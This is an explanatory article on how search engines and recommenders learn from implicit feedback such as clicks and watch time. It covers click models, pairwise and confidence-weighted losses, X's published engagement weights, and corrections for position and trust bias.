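# Implicit feedback and proxy metrics as stand-ins for user satisfaction

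## What is implicit feedback, and why do systems learn from it?

Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records as a person uses it, such as a click, a purchase or the minutes spent on a video, and that its operators treat as evidence of what the person prefers. Explicit feedback is a judgment the person gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a survey answer or a label marking a search result as relevant. Search engines, shops, streaming services and social networks must choose a few items to show out of a great many, and most use implicit feedback to train the software that makes this choice, usually because it is more plentiful. Everyone who uses a service produces it, while few people stop to say what they wanted or whether they were satisfied with what they got.

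The boundary between explicit and implicit feedback is not sharp. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, a review of the field, Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018) distinguish the two by the person's intention and treat the difference as a continuum. Someone who saves a page in a folder called "My Favorites" plainly approves of it, but saves it for their own convenience, not to inform a system. Even a star rating may be a private reminder. A rating of a song is also explicit feedback about the song but implicit feedback about the artist.

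Suppose a reader opens a news app whose home screen is a ranked feed of stories, scrolls past 40 headlines and taps 3 of them. An impression is one showing of one item to one person, so the app logs 40 impressions and 3 clicks. The click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, or 7.5% for this visit. Engagement is the general name for the interactions the app records, including clicks, reading time, likes, comments and shares. Retention is whether people come back after a stated interval, such as a week. When the app's engineers write a new ranking formula, they compare it with the old one in an A/B test, randomly assigning readers to the two versions and measuring the difference in CTR, retention or another metric. Because the assignment is random, a large difference is probably due to the formula rather than to differences between the two groups of readers.

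All these quantities come from the app's logs, but user satisfaction is the reader's own judgment that what the app showed was worth having, and the only direct way to learn it is to ask. An engineer who uses CTR in place of satisfaction is using a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure.

### A ranking system in outline

The news feed runs as a loop. A fast, rough filter picks a few hundred candidates from all the available stories. A slower model then predicts how likely the reader is to click, share or comment on each one. The system combines these predictions into one score per story, sorts the stories by score and shows the top of the list. It logs what the reader does with each story it shows, and engineers retrain the model on the log, so readers' actions affect what the feed shows later.

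The documentation that X (2026), formerly Twitter, publishes for its "For You" feed describes a real system of this kind. The company released the code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it in May. The system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider network. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post, including liking, replying, clicking, pausing to read, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and ranks the posts by their totals. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a higher probability of any of them lowers a post's score. X has also removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, so the model estimates relevance from the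 user's past likes, replies and shares.

Recommendation systems predict clicks and replies because companies can measure them quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, gives this standard explanation in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University. A company may ultimately care about advertising revenue, contented users who return, and perhaps civic goals. But nobody can measure how showing one story to one person affects any of these goals, so they can't guide the software's individual choices. Engagement yields a result for every impression within seconds. According to a second essay from the institute, companies tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because these represent the attention they sell to advertisers. The same metric may therefore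 be a proxy for both the reader's satisfaction and the company's income, though it need not be equally good at both.

### What a click can stand for

Suppose the reader types "train strike Friday" into the app's search box and taps a result. The tap is some evidence of relevance, meaning that the story matches the query. The feed has no query, so a tap there is evidence of interest, meaning that the headline caught the reader's attention. A tap is weaker evidence of satisfaction, because it comes before the reader has read the story. It is weaker still as evidence of long-run benefit, such as whether a year of using the app leaves the reader better informed, or glad to have kept it.

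A proxy can track one of these and miss another. A lurid headline on an empty story attracts interest but disappoints readers. A story about a change in pension rules may get few taps because its headline is dull, yet still be the most useful item in the feed for those who open it.

*Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (Kelly and Teevan, 2003) summarises a 2001 experiment in which Claypool and colleagues gave 75 students a modified browser, let them browse freely for 20 to 30 minutes and asked them to rate each page as they closed it. The students rated 1,823 of the 2,267 pages they saw. Time on a page and total scrolling both rose with the ratings, but the number of mouse clicks on the page did not predict them. Two signals from the same visit can therefore differ widely in what they reveal. The result does not count against CTR, because clicks within a page differ from the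 click that opens it.

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) used a large set of logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu to test methods that correct click data for known distortions, such as the extra clicks the top result gets because of its position. The methods reliably improved models' click predictions, but did not consistently bring their rankings closer to those of expert judges. The data cannot show whether the click-based rankings or the experts' rankings would have satisfied more users, since neither clicks nor expert labels record satisfaction.

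The gap between a proxy and user satisfaction matters more once a company starts to optimise the proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, according to Narayanan, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous on the site.

### Why behaviour displaced labels and ratings

Search companies used to train their ranking models on the judgments of paid experts, who graded how well each document matched a query. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, acknowledged that experts provide high-quality data but thought them too expensive for most situations. Oosterhuis (2020), in *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings*, lists cost among several objections. Hired judges cannot represent the preferences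 of an individual user, and it would be wrong to have strangers grade search results from someone's private email. Labels also go out of date. A page about a train strike may be highly relevant on Thursday and useless by Saturday, and click logs reflect that change without another round of paid grading. Oosterhuis gives most weight to the objection that judges often interpret a query differently from the people who typed it.

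Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than expert labels. The Baidu dataset that Hager and colleagues used contains over 1.2 billion search sessions and 397,572 expert-labelled query-document pairs, or about 3,000 sessions for every label. But fewer than half of the sessions in the sample they analysed contained any clicks.

Low cost is no longer enough reason to prefer clicks, because language models can now grade search results cheaply. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, had an open model label about 2.6 million query-document pairs. When the model saw all the results for a query at once, this took six to eight hours on eight graphics processors, or less than $50 at the hourly price they quote. They then trained one set of ranking models on these labels and another on clicks. The models trained on clicks did better on common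 queries but worse on moderately common and rare ones.

According to Yu and colleagues, most results for a common query are already on topic, and clicks help to separate the pages people prefer from the rest, partly by reflecting a page's authority and quality. Rare queries get too few clicks to learn from. If this explanation is right, behaviour keeps an advantage over any hired or artificial judge because it comes from the users themselves, choosing among options that would all look acceptable to an outsider.

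Ratings also come from users, but they take effort to give. Jannach and colleagues point out that on Amazon, some popular products have many ratings while most of the catalogue has none. In many domains only a few heavy users rate enough to be useful, and a model that learns from ratings alone may over-represent their tastes. Many people also rate a film on its quality rather than on how much they enjoyed it, so their ratings are a poor guide to what they would like to watch on a weekday evening. Behaviour covers everyone, but it is less certain evidence of what they like. A shopper may have bought the item for a friend or regretted it the next day, and a reader may have stayed on a page for a long time because they were absorbed, confused or out of the room.

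### From newsgroups to thumbs

Researchers weighed these advantages and drawbacks before most people had used the web. InfoScope, a filter for Usenet's online discussion groups, combined explicit feedback with a record of whether the user read or ignored each message, saved or deleted it, and posted a reply. Its developer, Stevens, reported in 1993 that implicit feedback worked well for tracking long-term interests because it was constant and unobtrusive (Oard and Kim, 2001, *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*).

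A year later Morita and Shinoda tested reading time. For six weeks, eight people read every article posted to their newsgroups, about 8,000 in all, and rated their interest in each. They spent longer on the articles they found interesting, but saving, copying or replying to an article had no relation to interest. The best cut-off was 20 seconds. About 70% of the articles read for longer than that were interesting, but only 30% of all the interesting articles were read for that long. Kelly and Teevan, who describe the study, concluded that implicit measures are generally less accurate than explicit ones but attractive because they require no effort from the user and accumulate in large quantities. The field has largely acted on that conclusion since.

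Companies used both implicit and explicit feedback. In the late 1990s, Amazon based recommendations on what customers bought together. Netflix relied on star ratings, and in 2006 it released 100 million ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best improvement on its predictions. Social networks started learning from feedback later. In 2010, Facebook's formula still used weights that engineers had set by hand, for example to favour photos over text, and machine learning on engagement later replaced it.

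Netflix replaced its star ratings with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down in April 2017. Liedtke (2017), in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away*, attributed the change to the company's dissatisfaction with how much feedback it was getting from its 94 million subscribers. Netflix wrote in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* (2017) that one reason for the shortage was that many members did not understand what the stars were for, because star ratings on shopping and review sites feed a public average. Netflix had tested the thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and collected 200% more ratings, according to Samuelson (2017) in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*.

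A thumb is still explicit feedback, but Netflix also replaced the star score beside each title with a percentage match based solely on the member's viewing habits and behaviour. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) reports that Todd Yellin, the company's vice president of product, had remarked on a big disconnect between how people rated titles and what they watched. Although that disconnect could be a reason to distrust either the ratings or the viewing data, Netflix built its new score on the viewing data.

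Making a question easier to answer brings in more answers, but they remain rare. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" in a small panel beneath the video as it plays, and they can answer with a single tap on Satisfied, Dissatisfied or Uncertain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform attaches the question to only about 0.5% of video views, because it interrupts people, and that viewers click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see. Fewer than one view in 10,000 therefore yields an answer, while every view yields a watch time. In ordinary training the behavioural data would swamp the answers, so Li and colleagues had to build a separate channel for them into their model. The answers also exclude people who swipe away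 at once, because the panel appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video.

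## How does user behaviour become a training target?

To train a ranking model on a log of behaviour, engineers first turn the log into examples with right answers. They then choose a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and train the model to minimise the total loss. The main methods differ most in what they assume about items a person did not click.

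Behaviour contains little evidence of dislike, so a model trained on it needs some assumption about the items people did nothing with. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes this missing-negatives problem in a recommender built from television viewing records. Someone who did not watch a show may dislike it, but may also never have heard of it or have been out that evening. A model trained on star ratings can leave out the shows a person has not rated, because the ratings include low ones. A model trained only on the shows people watched would have no negative examples, and could reach zero loss by predicting that everyone likes everything. Its negatives have to come from the shows people did not watch, including some they would have enjoyed.

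### Predicting the click

The simplest method makes one training example out of each impression. The label y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if they did not. From what it has on the reader, the story and the occasion, the model calculates a score s, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s), which always lies between 0 and 1. The logistic loss for that impression is

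loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When the reader clicked, only the first half of the formula counts. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the click a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. When the reader did not click, only the second half counts, and a lower probability gives a lower loss.

By minimising the loss over many impressions, the model learns to estimate the click-through rate for each kind of reader and story. Suppose the model cannot tell n impressions apart, so it predicts the same click probability p for all of them, and k of them led to clicks. Their total loss is −k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = k/n, the observed click-through rate.

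In the news app visit described earlier, the app showed 40 headlines and the reader tapped 3, which gives 3 positive examples and 37 negative ones. The 37 may include a headline the reader never noticed, one that annoyed them, and one that told them all they wanted to know, but all are labelled 0. Stories the app did not show are absent from the data.

These labels are correct as a record of clicks, because the reader did not tap those 37 stories. They are wrong only when someone treats the predicted click probability as a measure of how much the reader would like the story. Missing negatives are a problem of interpretation here, and a fairly limited one, because the app at least put every negative example on the screen.

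### Comparing items in pairs

A click can also serve as a comparison. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims aimed to train a search engine from its own query log, without the expert relevance judgments that earlier methods needed. He treated a clicked result as preferred to every unclicked result above it. Suppose a reader searches for "train strike Friday", gets ten stories, and clicks the third and fifth. The rule yields five preferences: the third story over the first and second, and the fifth over the first, second and fourth. It yields no preference between the third and fifth, and none involving the five stories below the fifth.

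The rule depends on the assumption that people read down a list, so anyone who tapped the fifth result had seen the fourth and passed over it. This is a more cautious way to find negatives than labelling all eight untapped stories 0, because the reader may never have looked at the sixth to the tenth. Joachims then trained a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to give the preferred result in each pair the higher score.

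This cautious rule can only prefer a lower result to a higher one, so a tap on the top result produces no preference. Reversing the list would satisfy every preference drawn from it. The rule can therefore show where a ranking is wrong but never confirm that it is right, so training needs something else to preserve a good order. A result's position also distorts how often users click it, an effect called position bias.

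A shop's purchase records often contain no ranked list to read in this way. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, applied pairwise comparison to such records with a method they named Bayesian personalised ranking. Each training example consists of a user, an item i that the user has clicked or bought, and an item j that they have not. The loss is

loss = −log σ(score of i − score of j)

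where σ is the same function that turned the score into a probability above. If the two items have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when i is ahead by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when i is behind by 2. Only the difference matters, so the method learns an order and not the probability of a click or a purchase.

*Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) defines the negatives as all the items in the catalogue that the user has not interacted with. For a customer who has bought 20 of a shop's 100,000 products, matching each purchase with each unbought product makes about two million pairs. Rendle and colleagues therefore trained on pairs drawn at random. They found that this method made two common types of recommender rank items better than the usual training methods did.

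The assumption, taken literally, is that a customer prefers everything they have bought to everything they have not, including products that went on sale yesterday. This is false for the products a recommender is meant to find, which the customer would like but has not yet come across. The method can still work, probably because such products are a tiny share of any large catalogue, so a random unbought product is usually one the customer has no use for. When a pair wrongly lowers the ranking of a product the customer would have liked, purchases by people with similar tastes raise it again, unless nobody has bought the product yet.

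### Treating behaviour as confidence

Hu and colleagues also drew their negatives from the whole catalogue, but gave them little weight. They recorded how much of a show each viewer had watched as a number r: 0.7 for someone who saw 70% of it, 2 for someone who saw it twice, and 0 for someone who never saw it. From r they calculated two quantities. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

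c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with viewing, and a value of 40 worked well in the experiments. At that value, confidence is 1 for a show the viewer never watched, 29 for one they watched 70% of, and 81 for one they watched twice.

They separated the two quantities because the amount of viewing is a poor measure of liking. A viewer may watch their favourite film only once but watch a series they quite like every week. The weekly viewing is still better evidence that they like the series, because a single viewing could be an accident, such as leaving the television on after the previous programme.

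The model itself is a matrix factorisation. It gives every viewer a list of numbers, x, and every show another list, y, each typically 20 to 200 numbers long. To predict a preference, it multiplies the two lists together entry by entry and adds up the results, written x·y. Training minimises

total loss = Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)

The first sum runs over every combination of viewer and show. The term with λ keeps the numbers small, which stops the model from fitting noise in the data. Because c multiplies the squared error, a wrong prediction about a show someone watched twice adds 81 times as much to the total as an equally wrong one about a show they never watched.

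A single unwatched show is therefore weak evidence of dislike, but there are so many that together they can outweigh the watched ones. If a service offers 10,000 shows and a viewer has watched 50 of them once each, the watched shows have a combined weight of 50 × 41, or 2,050. The unwatched shows total 9,950, nearly five times as much.

Liking and confidence are also less separate in practice than in theory. A large c pulls the prediction closer to 1, and the system recommends the shows with the highest predictions. Shows that resemble the ones a person watched most therefore tend to come first, much as they would if viewing time were treated as a measure of liking.

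Summing over every combination of viewer and show can mean several billion terms, too many for the training methods then used on ratings. Hu and colleagues used a formula that gives the exact best numbers for each viewer when the shows' numbers are held fixed, and for each show when the viewers' numbers are held fixed. Their program alternated between the two steps, typically about ten times. The amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of viewings on record, which made it practical to use the entire catalogue as negative evidence.

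### Weighting clicks by watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks candidate videos and another ranks them. To make the ranking network predict expected watch time instead of click probability, YouTube returned to the simple click model and changed the weights of its training examples. This method, weighted logistic regression, weights each clicked impression in proportion to the seconds the person watched and gives each unclicked impression a weight of one (*Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, blog summary, 2016).

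Why this predicts watch time takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the model has no information that separates N impressions, that k of them led to clicks, and that the clicks produced T seconds of viewing in total. The weighted loss is

loss = −T log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when T/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranged, this gives the odds:

p/(1 − p) = T/(N − k)

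The average watch time per impression is T/N. The odds have the same numerator but a slightly smaller denominator, so they are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − CTR). When few impressions lead to clicks, that factor is close to 1, so the odds approximate the expected watch time. The odds also equal e^s, where s is the model's score, so the system can compute them directly from the score.

Take two videos with 1,000 impressions each.

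| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 50 | 100 |
| Seconds watched per click | 120 | 30 |
| Total seconds watched | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Click-through rate | 5% | 10% |
| Watch time per impression | 6 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Learned odds | 6,000/950 ≈ 6.3 | 3,000/900 ≈ 3.3 |

Ranking by click-through rate puts video B first, while ranking by the learned odds puts video A first. p is no longer the probability of a click. It is 0.86 for video A, although only one impression in 20 led to a click.

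The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If a third video gets 500 clicks in 1,000 impressions and people watch it for 12 seconds per click, it averages 6 seconds per impression, the same as A. Its odds are 6,000/500, or 12, nearly double A's. The method therefore favours videos with high click-through rates. In a feed where videos start automatically, there are almost no unclicked impressions to divide by, so the formula stops working. Other companies have predicted watch time directly. According to Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems*, the streaming service Tubi used YouTube's weighted loss as its baseline and argued that a model trained on watch time can do better.

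This construction counts an unclicked impression as zero seconds of viewing, which accurately records what the viewer did but not necessarily what they wanted.

### Adding several behaviours together

The weighted sum that ranks posts on X is an example of a value model, a formula that combines predictions of several behaviours into one score. With P for a predicted probability and w for a weight that the company has chosen, it is

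score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

The system can learn the probability of each action in the same way as a click probability, so a post that the reader scrolled past becomes a negative example for every action in the list. But the list can include blocks, mutes, reports and taps on "not interested", which are real evidence of dislike that a system recording only clicks or purchases does not have. People seldom take these actions, so they supply only a few of the missing negatives.

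Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, together with its weights. Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (Knight First Amendment Institute) notes that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. The formula was not in the code, because Twitter adjusted the weights often and stored them separately. Twitter soon replaced the first published weights, which counted a like for more than a retweet. The engineers said those numbers were left over from Jack Dorsey's time as chief executive, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

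X's code releases of January and May 2026 omitted the weights. On 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it was using, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists them. The table below compares them with the revised 2023 weights, taken from Landian News, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and OpenTweet's *X Open-Sourced Its Algorithm on GitHub*.

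| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, one prediction with one weight covered "not interested", mutes and blocks. The largest positive weight was 75, for a reply that the post's author then responded to. In August 2026, the largest was 20, for copying a link to the post. The weight was 5 for quoting a post or sending it in a private message, 4 for following the author, 0.4 for clicking on the post and 0.2 for clicking a link in it.

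Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. In a hypothetical example, the model predicts 4 likes, 1 repost and 4 replies per 1,000 impressions for a post that asks a provocative question, and 20 likes, 12 reposts and 1 reply for a post that shows a useful chart of rail fares. With the 2023 weights, the question scores 2 + 1 + 54 = 57 and the chart scores 10 + 12 + 13.5 = 35.5, so the question ranks first. If the reply weight drops from 13.5 to 5, as it did between the two releases, the question scores 23 and the chart 27, so the chart ranks first. The order changes at a reply weight of about 6.3, and the behavioural data don't show whether the weight should be higher or lower than that.

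Each weight in the August release multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, as X explained in a comment it added to the code a day later. Many readers misunderstood this. Social Media Today described the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). According to X's comment, a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term for a typical post subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. A large weight may therefore mean only that an action is rare, so the weights don't show what the company values most.

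### What X's system predicts in 2026

The weights keep changing. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a release from around the start of December 2026, puts the like weight at 0.708 and the click weight at 0.274. The penalty for "not interested" had grown in four steps since August, from −43.2 to −55.72, while the penalties for mutes, blocks and reports had not changed.

X's documentation lists 15 predicted actions, but people who have read the code count more, depending on the release and on what they count as a separate prediction. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted study of the August code, counted about 60 predictions. Some predictions are amounts rather than probabilities, such as how many seconds the reader will spend looking at a post.

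In 2023 Narayanan concluded that Twitter's formula apparently did not count pausing over a tweet, and approved, because ranking by such reactions would amplify trashy posts that people can't help staring at. By August 2026, JOPR reports, the formula did count predicted viewing time, with a weight of 0.004 per second. A like had a weight of 0.5, but that weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of a like. If that probability is 2%, the like adds 0.01 to the score, the same as two and a half seconds of predicted viewing. JOPR cautions against reading the weights as exchange rates, because the real contributions depend on how the model scales its outputs. Even so, predicted viewing time could be among the predictions that most affect the order of the feed, despite having one of the smallest weights in the formula.

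After the sum, the system adjusts the scores by fixed rules. When several posts by one author are candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the reader does not follow keep 75% of their score. When the reader and the author follow each other, the author's original posts have a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. A final step moves similar posts apart.

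X has dropped its hand-engineered features, but Machine Learning At Scale found that engineers still tune the weighted sum of predictions by hand. Mick found that the December code includes a prediction of whether a viewer will finish a video, with a weight of 0. By changing that weight, X could make finished videos count in every user's ranking without retraining the model. Some companies also add a predicted survey answer to such a sum.

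## What does a click measure besides relevance?

A model trained on clicks learns to predict whatever makes people click, and relevance is only one of the causes. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims describe a search engine they built for an archive of academic papers. Its users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries. When the researchers moved the fiftieth result to first or second place, users clicked it more often than they had clicked the fifth. The fiftieth result is unlikely to have matched the query better than the fifth on average, so it got the extra clicks because of its position on the page.

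Position could affect clicks in two ways. People may never look at a result far down the list, or they may look at several results and favour the one at the top. A click log can't distinguish between these, because it doesn't record what people looked at.

### The eye-tracking study

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) used eye-tracking to record where students looked on Google's results page, and compared their clicks with human relevance judgments. In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates aged 18 to 23 answered ten questions by searching Google. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students chose their own queries and did not know that the researchers were interested in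 the results page. The eye-tracker gave usable data for 29 of them.

In the second phase, 22 students answered the same questions while a program between their browsers and Google altered some of the results pages. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, a longer account of the study by Joachims, Granka and colleagues. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page, usually ten results, in reverse. Usable eye-tracking data came from six, five and five students respectively. None of the students suspected that anyone had changed the results.

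For comparison with the clicks, five judges who had not taken part ranked the abstracts on each results page by how promising they looked. An abstract is the title, snippet and address that Google shows for a page. The judges saw the first-phase abstracts in random order, so Google's ranking could not sway them. When two judges each had a preference between two abstracts, they agreed on which was better in 89.5% of cases in the first phase and 82.5% in the second. These rates are roughly the most agreement one could expect between clicks and the judges.

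The students mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first and second results about equally often and at the third much less. Attention dropped again after the sixth, roughly where they had to scroll. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. They had looked at the result just below the one they clicked only about half the time. So people have usually seen and passed over the unclicked results above a click, but they may never have seen the ones below it.

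**Trust bias.** Although the students looked at the top two results about equally, they clicked the first far more often. This may be because Google put the better result first. To check, Joachims and colleagues took the second-phase pages on which the judges preferred one of the top two abstracts to the other. For pages where a student clicked exactly one of the two results, the table gives the number of clicks on the one whose abstract the judges preferred.

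| | Better abstract shown first | Better abstract shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

The better abstract got nearly all the clicks when it came first and fewer than half when it came second. If position had no influence, it would have got about the same share in either place. Joachims and colleagues call this effect trust bias because they think students trusted Google to put the best result at the top. The counts are small, and the significance test treats every page as independent although a handful of students produced them all. Trust is also only one possible explanation, since someone who takes the first result that looks good enough would click the same way without trusting Google.

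**Quality bias.** The reversed lists showed that a click also depends on the other results on the page. Students who saw these lists looked at more abstracts but clicked less often than the normal group (0.64 against 0.80 clicks per query), and they clicked lower down the page (average rank 4.03 against 2.66). They also clicked on worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the clicked abstracts had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' order for the reversed group, against 2.67 for the other two groups.

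A click is better evidence that an item was the best of those shown than that it was good. In a news app, a story may get more taps on a slow news day than it would have on a busy one, even though its value to readers is the same. The click-through rates of two stories are comparable only if the stories had similar competition.

Comparing results within a page avoids much of this trouble. The rule Joachims proposed in 2002, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked ones above it, agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time in the first phase, where guessing would have scored 50%. It did just as well on the reversed lists, at 83.0%. Preferring a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it scored 84.1% in the first phase, but that score is inflated because the rule mostly reproduces Google's own order. A person who blindly clicked the first result every time would have scored 62.4%.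 On the reversed lists, the rule scored 70%. Preferring later clicks to earlier ones worked badly, with 46.9% agreement in the second phase.

### Correcting for position

The usual correction starts from the examination model, which breaks a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(relevant)

A person clicks a result if they look at it and find it relevant. The chance of looking, e, depends only on the rank, and the chance of finding the result relevant, r, depends only on the result and the query. If a result appears n times at one rank, it should get about n × e × r clicks. Its click-through rate therefore estimates e × r, which understates r at ranks where people don't always look.

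Inverse propensity weighting removes the effect of e, the chance that a person examined the result (the propensity), by counting each click as 1/e clicks. A result shown n times gets about n × e × r clicks, where r is its relevance, so the weighted count is about n × r. Dividing by n leaves about r.

| | Story A, rank 1 | Story B, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being examined | 90% | 20% |
| True relevance | 0.3 | 0.6 |
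| Clicks | 270 | 120 |
| Click-through rate | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 600 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The weighting correctly ranks B above A. A's click-through rate is more than twice B's, but only 200 people actually saw B, and 120 of them clicked it.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used the same weights to train a ranking model. They scored a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so a list with relevant results in first and fourth place has a loss of 5, and one with them in first and second place has a loss of 3. If the system knew which results were relevant, it could compute this directly. A log reveals only the clicked ones, so they estimated the loss as

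estimated loss = Σ (new rank of the result ÷ e at the rank where the user saw it)

summing over clicked results only. A relevant result enters this sum with probability e and contributes its new rank divided by e, so on average it contributes exactly its new rank. Irrelevant results contribute nothing if nobody clicks them. The estimate is therefore right on average even for a ranking that no user has ever seen. It also eases the problem of missing negatives, because the system never has to decide why a result went unclicked.

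To test the method, Joachims and colleagues generated artificial clicks from a set of Yahoo search results that people had graded for relevance. The simulated users examined the tenth result 10% of the time, and about a third of their clicks fell on irrelevant results. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected model approached the quality of one trained directly on the grades. The uncorrected model hardly improved, because the additional clicks had the same bias.

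Position bias also affects how companies compare recommenders. In *Effects of Position Bias on Click-Based Recommender Evaluation*, Hofmann, Schuth and colleagues trained several film recommenders on a million ratings and simulated clicks on their top ten suggestions. When the simulated users examined all ten, click-through rate ranked the recommenders in the same order as the ratings did. When the chance of examining a film halved with each step down the list, the second- and third-best recommenders changed places, because click-through rate now depended mostly on the first film in each list. If real users behave like that, a company has some reason to care most about the first film, so the right order depends on how much a recommendation should count if the user never sees it.

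### Measuring how often people look

To apply the correction, a system needs a value of e for every rank. It can't calculate these values from the click-through rate at each rank, since higher results get more clicks partly because they are better. Joachims and colleagues separated the effect of rank from the effect of quality by showing the same result at different ranks. Their program swapped the top result with the one at a randomly chosen rank, down to the 21st.

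Suppose story A from the table takes part in such an experiment. It gets clicks on 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, of impressions at rank 1 and on 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, at rank 5. Its relevance is the same at both ranks, so the ratio of its click rates, 6/27, equals the ratio of the examination rates, 0.2/0.9. That ratio is enough to rank stories, because if every e were wrong by the same factor, the corrected estimates would all be off by a common factor and their order would stay the same.

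Joachims and colleagues ran the swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles and estimated that users examined the least-seen ranks about 12% as often as the first. They then trained a model on 21 days of ordinary clicks. In a live test that mixed the model's results with those of the engine's hand-tuned ranking, users significantly preferred the model's results. The test also used clicks to measure preference, so it shows that the correction produced a ranking people click more, but not whether they were more satisfied.

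Deliberately shuffling results makes them worse for some users. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a method that avoids this by using old logs. Companies often run several ranking formulas at once, for instance in A/B tests, and these put the same document at different ranks for the same query. The method can use those differences in place of deliberate swaps. It estimated examination rates better than earlier methods on two real systems, including Google Drive search.

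Radlinski and Joachims controlled for position without estimating examination rates. Their search engine grouped neighbouring results into pairs and flipped each pair with a probability of one half, so no result moved more than one place. When a user clicked the lower result of a pair, the system counted a vote for it over the one above. Each result spends half its time in the lower position, so position affects both vote counts equally, and the result with more votes per showing is probably more relevant. However, the method compares only neighbours, so a good result at rank 50 would need many flips to reach the top.

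### When the correction fails

The most common problem is noise. If each story has only 100 impressions, B gets about 12 clicks, and each counts as five. One extra click raises estimated relevance by 0.05 for B and 0.011 for A. The standard error is 0.16 for B and 0.05 for A. In the Yahoo simulation, the uncorrected model did better than the corrected one when there were few clicks.

Engineers usually limit the noise by clipping, which means setting a minimum examination rate. With a minimum of 0.5, a click on B counts as two instead of five, and B's estimate falls to 0.24. That is below A's 0.3, so the wrong order returns, as it would with any minimum above 0.4. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, finds it surprising that most researchers in this field emphasise that their methods are unbiased, yet use clipped and therefore biased versions in their experiments.

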